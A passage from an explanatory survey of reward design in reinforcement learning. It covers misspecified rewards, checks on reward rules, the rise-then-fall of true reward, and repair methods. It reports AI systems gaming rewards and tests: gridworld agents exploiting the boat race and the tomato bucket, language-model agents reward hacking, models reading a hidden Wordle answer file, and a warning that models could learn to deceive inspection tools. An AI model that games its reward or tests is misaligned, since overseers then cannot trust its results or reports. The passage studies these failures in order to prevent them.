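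Barzdukas and colleagues left open whether A takes over completely, but in this model it does. The three preference changes always sum to zero, so as the preference for failing falls without limit, the combined preference for A and B must rise without limit. The quantity e^(−preference) changes at the same rate for both actions, so it stays larger for B than for A by a fixed amount. It therefore can't approach zero for B, which limits how high B's preference can go, so only A's preference can keep rising.

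The argument holds only if A and B share the highest reward. If a third action earns more, the average eventually exceeds r, the second factor turns negative, and the likelier of A and B loses probability faster than the other. Natural gradient ascent is again an exception, because it leaves the ratio between the probabilities of equally rewarded actions unchanged.

The same mathematics applies if A and B are whole behaviours, such as "go to the coin" and "go right". Geodesic simulated an agent with one ineffective behaviour and two successful ones that differed only outside training. Runs with different starting mixtures had identical training curves, but only the run that started with more of the intended behaviour behaved well in new situations.

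Barzdukas and colleagues produced a related failure in Gemma 3 1B, a small language model. They first trained it to respond about half the time as "Alice", who answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and half the time as "Bob", who did the opposite. They then rewarded correct answers only on questions labelled A. Accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%, while accuracy on questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero, although the questions differed only in their labels. The model could still answer questions labelled B, but training had selected Alice, who refused them. The researchers built this starting policy deliberately, so the experiment shows that the failure is possible, not that it is common.

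### Reward as a goal or as a training force

Sutton and Barto treat reward as the designer's statement of the goal, which the agent tries to achieve as fully as it can. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, disagrees in the essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), arguing that reward acts on a network by strengthening the computations that led to it. If a designer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the computations that dealt with the rubbish, which may not involve the button. Turner therefore expects that trained agents will probably not come to value reward for its own sake.

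REINFORCE fits Turner's description closely. The return scales each update, but the policy doesn't need to receive the return as an input or represent it. The partner-following agent did receive its rewards as an input, and it still followed its partner into repeated penalties. The CoinRun agent also behaved as though training had strengthened "go right", which had always come before the reward.

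Other results favour the older view. With enough exploration, Q-learning with a table reaches the optimal policy from any starting values, so the reward rule alone determines what it learns in the situations it trains on. In the three-action model, the agent works honestly for most of the first 1,800 updates and cheats after that. Someone who considered only which behaviour was being strengthened would predict the honest work, while someone who considered only the highest reward would predict the cheating. Agents that plan are a clearer exception to Turner's account. A program that chooses its moves by value iteration uses the reward rule directly, so it does optimise reward.

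These toy agents can't show whether a large network would learn to pursue reward itself. A policy with three preference numbers can't represent the idea of reward, so it couldn't pursue reward.

In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, argues that the choice of reward function deserves much more study. Researchers have put great effort into learning algorithms, Byrnes says, and little into finding out which reward functions would give a very capable agent good motives. Byrnes agrees that reward shapes motives but is not identical to them. If learning continues long enough, though, Byrnes expects the motives to fit the reward function ever more closely, including its mistakes, while stopping early leaves them dependent on the path training happened to take. The three-action agent shows both problems on a small scale, since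 it is honest after 400 updates only because of where it started.

Byrnes is particularly concerned about reward functions that depend only on an agent's outward behaviour, and suggests studying ones that also depend on the agent's thoughts, as Byrnes believes human social instincts do. In the model, a reward that could distinguish A from B would break the tie between them.

One reply is that even a well-designed reward function leaves a lot undecided. The corridor agents learned opposite behaviour from the same correct rule, which is a reason to work on training situations and starting policies as well. Geodesic concentrates on the starting policy for this reason. Rewarding an agent's internal computations is also risky. Shah and colleagues see promise in tools that inspect those computations, but warn that training against the tools could produce a model that deceives them too.

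## Checking the rule and the trained agent

Before training, a designer can calculate the return a reward rule gives particular behaviours and ask whether people would rank those behaviours the same way. After training, the designer can score the agent on the task measure. The calculations take less work, but they cover only behaviour the designer thinks of.

### Eight checks on the rule

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* proposes eight checks for reward functions. Failing any of the first four reveals a fault, while failing one of the last four is a warning.

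| Check | Question to ask | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Does a reward encourage a method instead of measuring an outcome? | A bonus for each step towards the goal |
| Preference order | Would people rank two runs the other way round? | Covering four pieces of dirt earns more than delivering three |
| Risk | How often could an attempt fail before doing nothing had the higher return? | A car may crash on most trips |
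| Loopholes | Does a bad habit of the trained agent raise its return? | A boat circles for points |
| Missing outcomes | Does the rule leave out something that matters? | Passenger comfort |
| Double counting | Do two terms measure the same outcome? | Penalties for both collisions and repair costs |
| Trial and error | Did the designer adjust the rule until one agent behaved well? | Weights that suit only one algorithm |
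| Incomplete description | Has the designer written down the discount factor, the ending conditions and the length of a time step? | An unexplained time limit |

The loophole check needs a trained agent, or at least a hand-written policy. The paper suggests estimating the return of a run that contains the bad behaviour, then making the smallest change that removes the behaviour and estimating the return again. If the original run has the higher return, the rule probably has a loophole.

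The paper applied these checks to published reward functions for self-driving cars. Seven of the nine it could evaluate gave a higher return to a car that crashed halfway through its trip than to one that stayed parked. The other two ranked this pair correctly but still rewarded driving that was far too risky. Even under the strictest function, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as the paper's estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds and still earn a higher average return than a parked car.

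All eight research teams that described their design process used trial and error. This can hide a fault, because the final rule may suit only the algorithm and amount of training that the designer happened to use. The paper accepts trial and error for shaping rewards, and when watching an agent changes the designer's understanding of the task.

### The risk check in a gridworld

Jueng's grid provides an example of the risk check. If there is no discounting, as in the paper, and episodes stop after 40 steps, walking to the goal has a return of 9.3, bumping against a wall for the whole episode −4, and falling into the nearest pit −10.3, which is a sensible order.

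Now suppose the agent reaches the goal with probability p and otherwise falls into the pit. Setting out is worth the same as staying put when

9.3p − 10.3(1 − p) = −4

which gives p = 0.32. Setting out therefore has the higher return even if the agent falls into a pit two times in three. If a pit stands for a broken robot, and the designer would accept at most one fall in 20 attempts, the pit penalty has to be about 256 instead of 10.

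With a time limit of 104 steps or more, staying put would have a lower return than falling into a pit, and the rule would fail the preference check as well.

In Jueng's grid, where every move succeeds, the larger penalty would not change the optimal policy, which never falls. It would matter if the robot could slip, and it would also affect learning, since an agent that still falls often might learn to stand still. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* considers this problem and suggests keeping the correct penalty in the rule but starting training with a smaller one and raising it as the agent improves.

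### Scoring a rule against people's rankings

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned the preference check into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run. A person compares pairs of trajectories, the designer calculates which of each pair has the higher return, and the coefficient measures how well the two rankings agree:

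coefficient = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)]

P is the number of pairs that the reward rule and the person rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X is the number of pairs that tie only under the reward rule, and Y is the number that tie only for the person. The result is 1 for full agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

In the paper's example, a safe drive has a return of 10, staying parked has a return of 0 and a crash has a return of −50. A policy that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes otherwise has an expected return of 4. Most people would rank this policy below staying parked, but its expected return is higher. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

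The score depends heavily on which trajectories the person sees. Suppose four runs of Osei's cleaning robot deliver four, three, two and no pieces of dirt, and none of them covers any dirt. The sensor reading and the task score rank these runs identically, so the coefficient is 1. Adding one run that covers all four pieces lowers it to 0.44, but a designer who never thought of covering would not have included that run and would have approved the rule. Muslimani and colleagues collected trajectories from agents partly trained on different reward functions, which may reveal behaviour that a designer would not think of.

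The coefficient doesn't require a written, correct reward function. Potential-based shaping doesn't change the coefficient if the trajectories in each pair start from the same situation. It also needs few comparisons, at least in a small world. In a four-by-four grid where the agent must find food and water, scores based on 12 trajectories closely matched scores based on 1,200.

In one study, 11 practitioners chose the better of two reward functions 65% of the time when they saw only the functions, and 93% when they also saw the coefficient. The ranking behind the coefficient came from the task's own evaluation score, so it was more reliable than a real person's might be. The study also didn't count the time needed to rank the trajectories.

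Writing a reward rule is harder than choosing between two existing ones. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. Agents trained on the resulting rules landed on the pad 63% of the time if the designer had seen the coefficient and 20% if not. The two groups had only six and five people, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. The work was slow in both groups. Designers made an average of 44 adjustments with the coefficient and 50 without it.

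*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive method for validating driving rewards apart from the eight checks, and described some of them as impractical to apply by hand to tasks as complex as driving. Checking a reward is much easier in a gridworld, because value iteration finds the behaviour with the highest return without the designer having to imagine it.

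### A score the agent never sees

Each test environment in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) has a hidden performance function that measures how well the agent does the task. Two of the environments test whether agents exploit a faulty reward.

In the boat race, the agent should sail clockwise round a ring of eight cells, four of which have arrows. Entering an arrow cell in that direction earns 3, and every step costs 1. Performance is the number of clockwise laps minus the number of anticlockwise ones. The agent can also repeatedly step back off one arrow cell and forward onto it again. Both behaviours enter an arrow cell in the right direction on every second step, so they gain 3 − 2 = 1 every two steps. Each therefore earns 50 in an episode of 100 steps, although the agent completes about 12 laps by sailing round the ring and none by stepping back and forth.

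The rule therefore rewards racing no more than stepping back and forth, so which one the agent learns depends on the learning process. Stepping back and forth is probably easier to learn, because it requires the right action in only two cells instead of eight.

The second environment is the tomato world that Laidlaw and colleagues also used, but with a bucket instead of a sprinkler. The agent earns reward for every tomato that looks watered, and all of them look watered when it steps into one cell and puts the bucket over its head. This exploit is the optimal policy. The agent can water the tomatoes by walking over them, but this earns less reward because each watered tomato has a 3% chance of drying out at every step. If the agent takes 20 steps to return to a tomato, the plant has a 46% chance of having dried out.

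Leike and colleagues tested two agents, each with two layers of 100 units. A2C is a policy gradient method with a learned baseline, and Rainbow is an improved deep Q-network. After a million steps, both agents earned high reward but performed poorly in the two environments. In one they went back and forth instead of racing, and in the other they used the bucket instead of watering.

The researchers trained each agent from 20 random starting points and left out the worst quarter of the runs. If they ranked runs by reward, this cut would have removed the runs that missed the exploit. The results are good evidence that ordinary agents learn these exploits, but not of how often they do.

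In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested language models in text versions of the same environments, with prompts that described neither the goal nor the reward. In the tomato world, GPT-5-mini earned a visible reward of 13.26 but a hidden score of 3.41. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.01 on both, so it gained nothing from the bucket.

In the boat race, Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and earned 24.07 in visible reward, close to the maximum of 25 for a 50-step episode. GPT-5-mini ended up moving between two cells and earned only 9.43, far less than steady back-and-forth movement would have earned. Its low hidden score therefore looks more like the result of poor play than of skilful gaming. Only the visible reward distinguishes the two, so a designer should always look at both scores.

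Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the visible reward. Training widened the gap between the two scores. They attribute this to an exploration failure, in which the models settled on a rewarding habit before finding a better one. That can be only part of the explanation in the boat race, because a model that had mastered going back and forth would earn no extra visible reward by discovering the lap.

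### Repeating the check with stronger agents

A reward rule that works with a weak agent may fail with a stronger one. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tested this in four environments. Agents controlled some of the cars in a traffic simulation, set social distancing rules during a simulated COVID outbreak, flew a plane in the video game Riverraid, and gave insulin to a simulated patient with diabetes.

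They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards of three kinds. Some gave the right outcomes the wrong weights, some replaced an outcome with a different measure, and one measured the right thing in too small an area. They then trained networks of different sizes and compared the proxy reward with the true reward. Depending on the environment, the largest network had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

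| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Did true reward fall? | Was the change sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Rewards speed instead of short commutes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Gives health too little weight | No | No |
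| COVID | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Diabetes | Measures health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

True reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those, it dropped sharply once the network passed a certain size, and the agent's behaviour changed at the same point. For example, when the proxy rewarded average speed, smaller networks merged their cars onto the highway and slowed the traffic slightly, while larger networks blocked the ramp, the same exploit Laidlaw and colleagues described. A designer who tested only small networks and extended the trend would not have predicted the sharp drop.

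Pan and colleagues also varied three other aspects of an agent's ability, each in one environment:

- **Training time.** In Riverraid, the proxy that undervalued smooth movement at first raised the true reward, but with more training the true reward fell. The table lists this proxy as harmless, so a rule can pass when the network grows and still fail when training continues.
- **Precision of actions.** In the traffic simulation, they rounded the agent's chosen acceleration to coarser or finer steps. Finer control left the proxy reward about the same and lowered the true reward.
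- **Quality of observations.** More random testing gave the COVID agent a better picture of the outbreak. Its proxy reward hardly changed, and its true reward fell slightly.

Whether some of these results count as failures depends on what one accepts as the true reward. The larger COVID networks imposed restrictions early, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because strict rules without visible illness would be unpopular. In the diabetes simulation, larger networks lowered the patient's health risk but used more insulin. At the paper's prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, the extra insulin saves money only if it prevents at least one visit per 4,200 units or so, but many patients would choose the safer treatment even if it cost more.

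Choosing a proxy that correlates with the true reward does not always prevent such failures. Pan and colleagues measured this correlation over 30 runs of each policy they checked, both early in training and at the highest proxy reward. It was usually positive, even where the true reward fell. The clear exception was the proxy that rewarded speed in merging traffic, which had a negative correlation.

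### Detecting a bad policy without the true reward

If the true reward is impractical to measure often, a designer can compare a new policy with one that people have already found acceptable. Pan and colleagues used a small or medium-sized network as this trusted policy. As the new policy ran, their detectors measured at intervals how differently the two policies would act in the same situation.

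They scored each detector by how often it gave a randomly chosen bad policy a higher warning score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would score 50%. A detector based on the average Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, scored 88.9% on a highway bottleneck but 45.2% on the COVID task. A detector based on the range of the Hellinger distance, another such measure, scored 88.1% on the COVID task but 57.1% on one of the merging tasks. Every detector they reported scored below 60% on at least one task, and a designer wouldn't know in advance which to trust.

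The test sets were also small. The COVID set had six bad policies and seven acceptable ones, so 88.1% means 37 correct comparisons out of 42. One author labelled the policies and left out the ambiguous ones, which probably made the task easier. The detectors measure only how much a policy differs from the trusted one, so they could flag a policy that is much better.

### Why true reward rises and then falls

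*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* explains the rise and fall geometrically. A policy's return is a weighted sum of its discounted visit counts, so each policy can be plotted as a point with those counts as coordinates. The possible points fill a solid with flat faces, and each corner represents at least one policy that never acts at random. A reward rule defines a direction in this space, and the return rises steadily as the policy moves that way.

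Inside the solid, the policy can move straight in the proxy's direction. If that direction is less than 90° from the true reward's direction, the true return rises too. Eventually the policy reaches a face, where the probability of some action has fallen to zero. It then has to move along the face, which may lower the true return while still raising the proxy return.

Suppose an agent chooses once per episode between careful work, careless work and doing nothing. The true rewards are 2, 1 and 0, while the proxy rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The agent starts by choosing each option a third of the time, so its average proxy reward is 1. Careful work earns this average, so the fastest way to raise the proxy return is to replace doing nothing with careless work and do careful work as often as before. Once the agent always works, it can raise the proxy return further only by replacing careful work with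 careless work.

| Stage | Careful | Careless | Nothing | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Face of the solid | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| Proxy optimum | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

The proxy return also rises more slowly after the turn, in this case half as fast for the same distance. The paper's stopping rule uses this warning sign. If the designer believes that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ, training should stop when

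gain in proxy return / distance moved < sin θ × initial rate of gain

In the example the angle is 60°, and sin 60° is 0.87. The rate falls to 0.5 of its initial value at the face, which is below 0.87, so training stops there, at the highest true return on this path. A designer who believed the angle was below 30° would have continued, because sin 30° is 0.5. The rule is cautious because it protects against every true reward within the assumed angle. If the proxy had been exactly right, stopping at the face would have needlessly given up a return of 0.33.

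The paper tested the theory in 30,400 cases, using small worlds with randomly generated rewards. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of them. Early stopping prevented every fall, but the average loss of reward ranged from 10% in randomly generated worlds to 44% in grids with a cliff. Falls tended to be larger when the proxy was further from the true reward, and slightly larger when the discount factor was higher. The number of states made no clear difference.

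Designers do not choose their proxies at random, so we can't infer much from the 19.3% about how often real rules fail. The experiments also calculated policies directly instead of training agents by trial and error, and learning algorithms only roughly follow the geometric path.

True reward does not always rise and then fall, either. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studied a language model that generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. As the number of answers grew, true reward sometimes fell from the start. In other cases it fell or stayed flat, then suddenly improved. A designer who stopped at the first fall would have missed that improvement.

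### Capability is only part of the explanation

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect more trouble from stronger agents when they pursue a fixed, imperfect objective about outcomes. Under the paper's conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe because causing a catastrophe takes great skill. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable results, much as early stopping does in the geometric example.

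Some recent experiments are consistent with this. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found that language models in one coding environment began to game their tests only above a certain size, and only once they showed signs of modelling what the test would accept.

Other evidence points the opposite way. In Riverraid, the proxy that penalised shooting made larger networks better at the real game, because they steered more skilfully, survived longer and collected points for passing checkpoints. *SpecBench* (2026) compared coding agents' scores on visible tests and hidden tests of the same program. Nearly all did well on the visible tests, but the gap between the two scores was smaller for stronger models, though even the strongest had one. A weak model may have a large gap simply because it writes fragile code, so the gap reflects poor coding as well as gaming.

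*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared four pairs of open models and found that reinforcement learning for reasoning raised the rate of specification gaming by 32% to 170%.

How often a model cheats depends partly on how easy the exploit is. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) hid the answer to the word game Wordle in a file and varied how hard the file was to find, across six levels. Models cheated less often at the harder levels. Two of the five models read the file in every run at the easiest level and in no runs at the other levels.

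A more capable agent is better at finding exploits, but also better at the task. Which ability has more effect depends on the returns of the two behaviours, how easily the agent can find each one, and what its earlier training rewarded. So a designer can't assume that a rule will remain safe, or become unsafe, as the agent improves. The designer has to compare reward with task score again after each change to the network, the training time, the actions or the observations.

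### From symptom to cause

The same bad behaviour can have several causes, as with the agents that walked into Jueng's pits. The table lists common symptoms and a test for each.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| High reward, low task score | Faulty rule | Calculate the optimal policy. If the bad behaviour is best or ties for best, change the rule. |
| Low reward, low task score | Exploration failure, or a network that can't represent a better policy | Start some episodes near the goal. If that doesn't help, try a table or a larger network. |
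| Reward stays at zero | Reward is too rare | Count how often a random policy earns it. |
| Task score rises, then falls | Over-optimised proxy, or unstable learning | Plot the reward too. If it keeps rising, suspect the proxy. |
| Good results in training, wrong goal in new situations | Goal misgeneralization | Calculate returns in the new situation. If the wrong behaviour earns less there, the rule is sound. |
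| Repeated runs learn different behaviours | A tie under the rule, or chance during exploration | Compare the returns of the behaviours. Equal returns mean a tie. |
| Mistakes persist although reward is near its maximum | Lax pass mark | Raise the mark and see whether mistakes become rarer. |

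## Correcting a reward rule

Designers usually correct a faulty reward rule by changing a number, retraining the agent and looking at the result. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. They then tested how well this method works, first by training large numbers of agents and then by watching experts use it.

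### Rewards that suit only one setting

The test world, Hungry Thirsty, is a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can move, eat or drink, and an episode lasts 200 steps. The agent is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only when it is not thirsty. It has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step, and it then stays thirsty until it drinks. The task measure is the number of steps without hunger. To write a reward rule, the designer chooses four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

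Booth and colleagues trained ten Q-learning agents on each of 5,196 such rules and ranked the rules by how well the agents did the task. They repeated this with other settings and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.07 between the rankings for discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, and 0.11 between those for learning rates of 0.25 and 0.05. One rule gave a reward of 0.1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Over 2,000 training episodes, it produced about 94,000 steps without hunger at a discount factor of 0.8 but about 13,000 at 0.99.

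Unlike the discount factor, the learning rate cannot change which policy is optimal, so the low agreement between learning rates must come from the learning process. Some of the disagreement may be due to chance, since each score averages only ten agents.

Agreement between algorithms was also poor. For 107 rules, tau ranged from −0.08 to 0.25 across pairs of four algorithms. In the most extreme case, the same rule scored 232,055 with a version of the deep Q-network and 107 with A2C. With 30 new agents per algorithm, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. A smaller gap is expected after selecting the most extreme result, but it was still large. A designer who tunes a rule on one algorithm should test it again before switching to another.

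### Judging moments instead of totals

In the second part of the study, 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly PhD students, each had an hour to choose a reward rule, an algorithm and its settings for the same world. Booth and colleagues used value iteration to check whether each submitted rule had an optimal policy that did the task as well as possible. Of the rules, 83% passed when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% passed when they were in opposite corners.

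The experts could have used the task measure as the reward, because every available algorithm could learn from 1 point for each step when the agent wasn't hungry. But all but one of the experts added other rewards.

Most of the errors arose because experts judged how good each state was in itself, as 83% of them did, although the agent maximises total reward over time. One expert gave a reward of 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. Each number is sensible for a single moment, but the best policy under this rule is to stand at the water and drink for ever.

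A rule from another expert shows how the total depends on the layout. It gave 1 for neither, 0.5 for only hungry, 0.5 for only thirsty and −0.05 for both. Suppose the agent walks to the food, eats until it gets thirsty and returns to drink, turning back early if thirst strikes on the way. Ignoring discounting, an average trip looks roughly like this:

| Distance from water to food | Steps walking, not thirsty | Steps eating | Steps thirsty | Reward per step |
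|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7 | 7.3 | 3.7 | 0.62 |
| 9 | 6.1 | 3.9 | 7.1 | 0.38 |

Staying at the water and drinking earns at least 0.44 per step, so the trip to the food is worth making from three steps away but not from nine. Booth and colleagues found the same for this rule. An expert who tested only the easy layout would have seen the right behaviour. This expert had even warned aloud that a positive reward for being only hungry would keep the agent at the water. Only 30% of the experts raised such concerns about accumulated reward.

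Booth and colleagues also report that 15 of 22 experts (68%) overfitted their rule. All 22 had tried several rules and submitted one that was correct in the easy layout, but these 15 had discarded a rule that did clearly better than the one they submitted with at least one of three standard algorithms. One expert discarded a rule that scored 138,092 with the deep Q-network and submitted one that scored 1,031. But the test is hard to pass, because the experts tried about four rules each, and a typical expert therefore had nine chances to fail, one for each pairing of three discarded rules with three algorithms. The researchers also replaced the algorithm the expert had chosen, which made the test harder.

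### The grid where turning is free

With trial and error, the designer must see what is wrong with the behaviour and work out which number caused it. *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that removes the second requirement. Its simplest test is a five-by-five grid in which the agent can step forward or turn 90 degrees clockwise. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for each forward step and 0 for turning. The episode ends at the goal or at a step limit.

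Suppose the goal is eight forward steps away and there is no discounting. Walking there has a return of 1 − 8 = −7, while turning on the spot until time runs out has a return of 0, so the agent spins. Even beside the goal, it gains nothing by entering, because the −1 for the last step cancels the +1 for reaching the goal.

A designer who understood this could raise the goal reward above 8 or penalize turns. If an episode lasts 100 steps and the route needs one turn, a penalty of c per turn gives spinning a total reward of −100c and walking a total reward of −(7 + c). Any penalty above about 0.07 makes walking better.

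Gajcin and colleagues instead let the designer mark bad behaviour. A deep Q-network trains for 20,000 steps, and the designer then looks at its ten best runs under the current rule. If a stretch of a run looks wrong, the designer marks it and says which part matters, in this case four turns in a row. A program makes 10,000 variations of the stretch that keep the turns and randomise the rest. A second network learns from these to predict how many times the designer has marked such behaviour, and the agent's reward becomes

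new reward = original reward − λ × predicted number of marks

(The published formula has a plus sign, but the paper describes the term as a penalty.) The agent then resumes training, and the cycle repeats.

With λ = 0.1, the agent did about as well after 50 rounds as one trained on the correct reward, and this took an average of three marks. One mark may not be enough because, if the prediction is accurate, it gives spinning a penalty of only 0.1 per step, so the agent can spin for 70 steps before it loses as much as it would by walking to the goal. After three marks, it can spin for only about 23 steps. Agents with λ at 0.01 or 0.05 did not reach the same level within 50 rounds. Agents with λ at 0.2 were slower than those at 0.1, which Gajcin and colleagues attribute to a penalty strong enough to discourage good actions too.

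An agent could avoid the penalty by turning three times and then stepping forward. This doesn't help in this grid, because it reduces the agent's total reward by 8 over 32 steps, more than walking to the goal does. But if stepping into a wall had no penalty, the agent could switch from turning to bumping into walls, and the designer would have to correct the reward rule again.

The amount of feedback depended on how many forms the bad behaviour could take. A stock-ordering task, in which the agent should order no more than five times a week, needed about four marks. A driving task, in which the agent should not keep changing lanes, needed 123. In all three tasks, a program did the marking by a fixed rule and made no mistakes. The counts also leave out the effort of watching runs. With ten runs in each of 50 rounds, a real designer would have to watch 500 runs, most of them without marking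 anything.

### Comparing runs with a trusted policy

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* also keeps the written rule and learns a correction to add to it, but a person only has to say which of two runs is better. One run comes from the agent trained on the current rule, and the other from a reference policy, such as one already in use. The reference policy doesn't have to be very good, as long as it provides a useful contrast.

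If the written rule ranks the two runs as the person did, the method is designed to leave both rewards unchanged. If the rule ranks them the other way round, the method can raise the better run's reward or lower the worse run's, and it is weighted towards lowering. For example, a preference for three deliveries by Osei's cleaning robot over four covered pieces would lower the reward for covering. This suits rules that reward something too generously, which account for most known cases of reward hacking, according to the paper. The weighting is relaxed over successive rounds in case the rule has some other fault.

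On the tasks Pan and colleagues used, the method did at least as well as learning a reward from scratch and needed far fewer comparisons. The comparisons came from simulated people who knew the true reward and made random errors. Real people would need to notice what was wrong with a long series of actions, such as insulin doses.

### The written rule as evidence

A correction that works in training can leave another mistake undiscovered. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) describes Alice, who is designing a program to buy flights. She would pay $5 more to avoid a stop and $3 more to avoid flying overnight. Her first rule penalises only the price, and the program picks a $6 flight with a stop over a $7 nonstop. She adds a penalty of 5 per stop, the program picks the nonstop flight, and she thinks she has finished. On the next set of flights, it buys a cheap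 overnight one. The stop penalty was correct, but she couldn't tell from the training flights that the rule also needed a penalty for flying overnight.

*Inverse Reward Design* proposes that an agent should treat a written rule as evidence about what the designer wants, and only for the situations the designer had in mind. It assumes that designers are more likely to write a rule if it leads to good behaviour in the training world. Let w be a candidate for the true reward, written as a list of weights on features such as steps taken or grass cells crossed. Let φ̃ be the average totals of those features when an agent follows the written rule w̃ in training. Then

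P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × e^(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the prior belief in the candidate w. The product w·φ̃ is the return that the training behaviour would have if w were the true reward, and β measures how good the designer is at choosing rules. Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every rule the designer could have written. A candidate therefore gains support if the observed training behaviour scores higher under it than the behaviour other rules would have produced.

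For example, suppose a robot earns 10 for reaching a target and loses 1 per step. The training map has a six-step route over dirt and a four-step route that crosses three cells of grass. The designer could have written a rule that leads to either route, and chose one that leads over dirt. Consider two candidates for the true reward, with β = 1:

| Candidate | Return over dirt | Return over grass | Chance of writing the dirt rule |
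|---|---|---|---|
| Each grass cell costs 2 | 4 | 0 | 98% |
| Grass costs nothing | 4 | 6 | 12% |

If both candidates were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the designer dislikes grass rises to 0.98/(0.98 + 0.12), or 89%.

The training map has no lava, so the weight on lava has no effect on behaviour in training. The written rule therefore provides no evidence about lava, even if it gives lava a weight of zero. Suppose the robot considers it equally likely that crossing a lava cell lowers the return by 0 or by 6. On a new map, it can reach the target in four steps across one lava cell or in eight steps around it. Crossing has a return of 6 or 0, with an average of 3, and the detour has a return of 2. A robot that maximises the average return would cross. The paper's robot compares the worst cases, 0 for crossing and 2 for the detour, and takes the detour.

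In the paper's experiments, robots that planned this way entered lava less often than robots that followed the written rule literally. The method also helped when two sensors agreed in training but not in the test, because the robot went to a target that both recognised. It worked less well when the written rule relied on a classifier that sorted each cell into a known terrain type. According to the paper, this was because the classifier's labels are not a simple weighted sum of the raw observations, which made it harder to find candidate rewards that matched the training behaviour.

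Planning for the worst case also makes the robot avoid possible gains. Even if the unknown cell might contain gold worth 6, the worst case would still be a loss of 6, so the robot would go round it. The method needs a model of the training world and a list of candidate rewards that includes one close to the true reward.

It also assumes that the written rule works in training. Booth and colleagues' study partly supports this assumption, since far more of the experts' rules were correct in the easy layouts than in the hardest one. But 17% failed even in the easy layouts, and an agent that treated those rules as good evidence would draw the wrong conclusions.

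Mindermann and colleagues get more information by asking the designer to choose among several rules. In the flight example, they would offer Alice two rules that both ignore stops. One picks a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. She chooses the second, which suggests that she would pay at least $2 more to avoid flying overnight. The program can learn this even though neither flight is her favourite.

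In tests with simulated designers, choosing from small sets of rules gave better results in new environments than the original method after as few as five questions. But the questions can only cover features that somebody has listed. If the program's data did not show which flights were overnight, no choice of weights could express Alice's preference.

### Reward rules written by language models

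A designer can also have a language model write, test and edit the reward rule. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (May 2026) tests this mainly in small gridworlds where an agent must find keys, open doors and reach a goal. The language model reads a description of the task and writes a short program that adds intermediate rewards. An agent then trains on these rewards with PPO for a trial of 500 episodes. If its success rate is too low, the language model revises the program using the results and any warnings. After at most three trials, a new agent trains for 3,000 episodes.

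Three conditions trigger a warning:

- **Possible reward hacking:** the average reward is above 0.5, but the success rate is below 20%.
- **Rewards too weak:** the average reward is below 0.1 and the success rate is below 10%.
- **No progress:** the success rate has improved by less than 5% over a trial of more than 1,000 episodes. This warning could never appear in the 500-episode trials.

The next table gives average success rates over the last 100 training episodes, with ten runs per entry. "One attempt" means the agent trained on the language model's first program. The last two tasks are simulated robot arms.

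| Task | No added rewards | One attempt | With revision | Written by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross a gap in lava | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| Key, door and goal, 5 × 5 | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Key, door and goal, 8 × 8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
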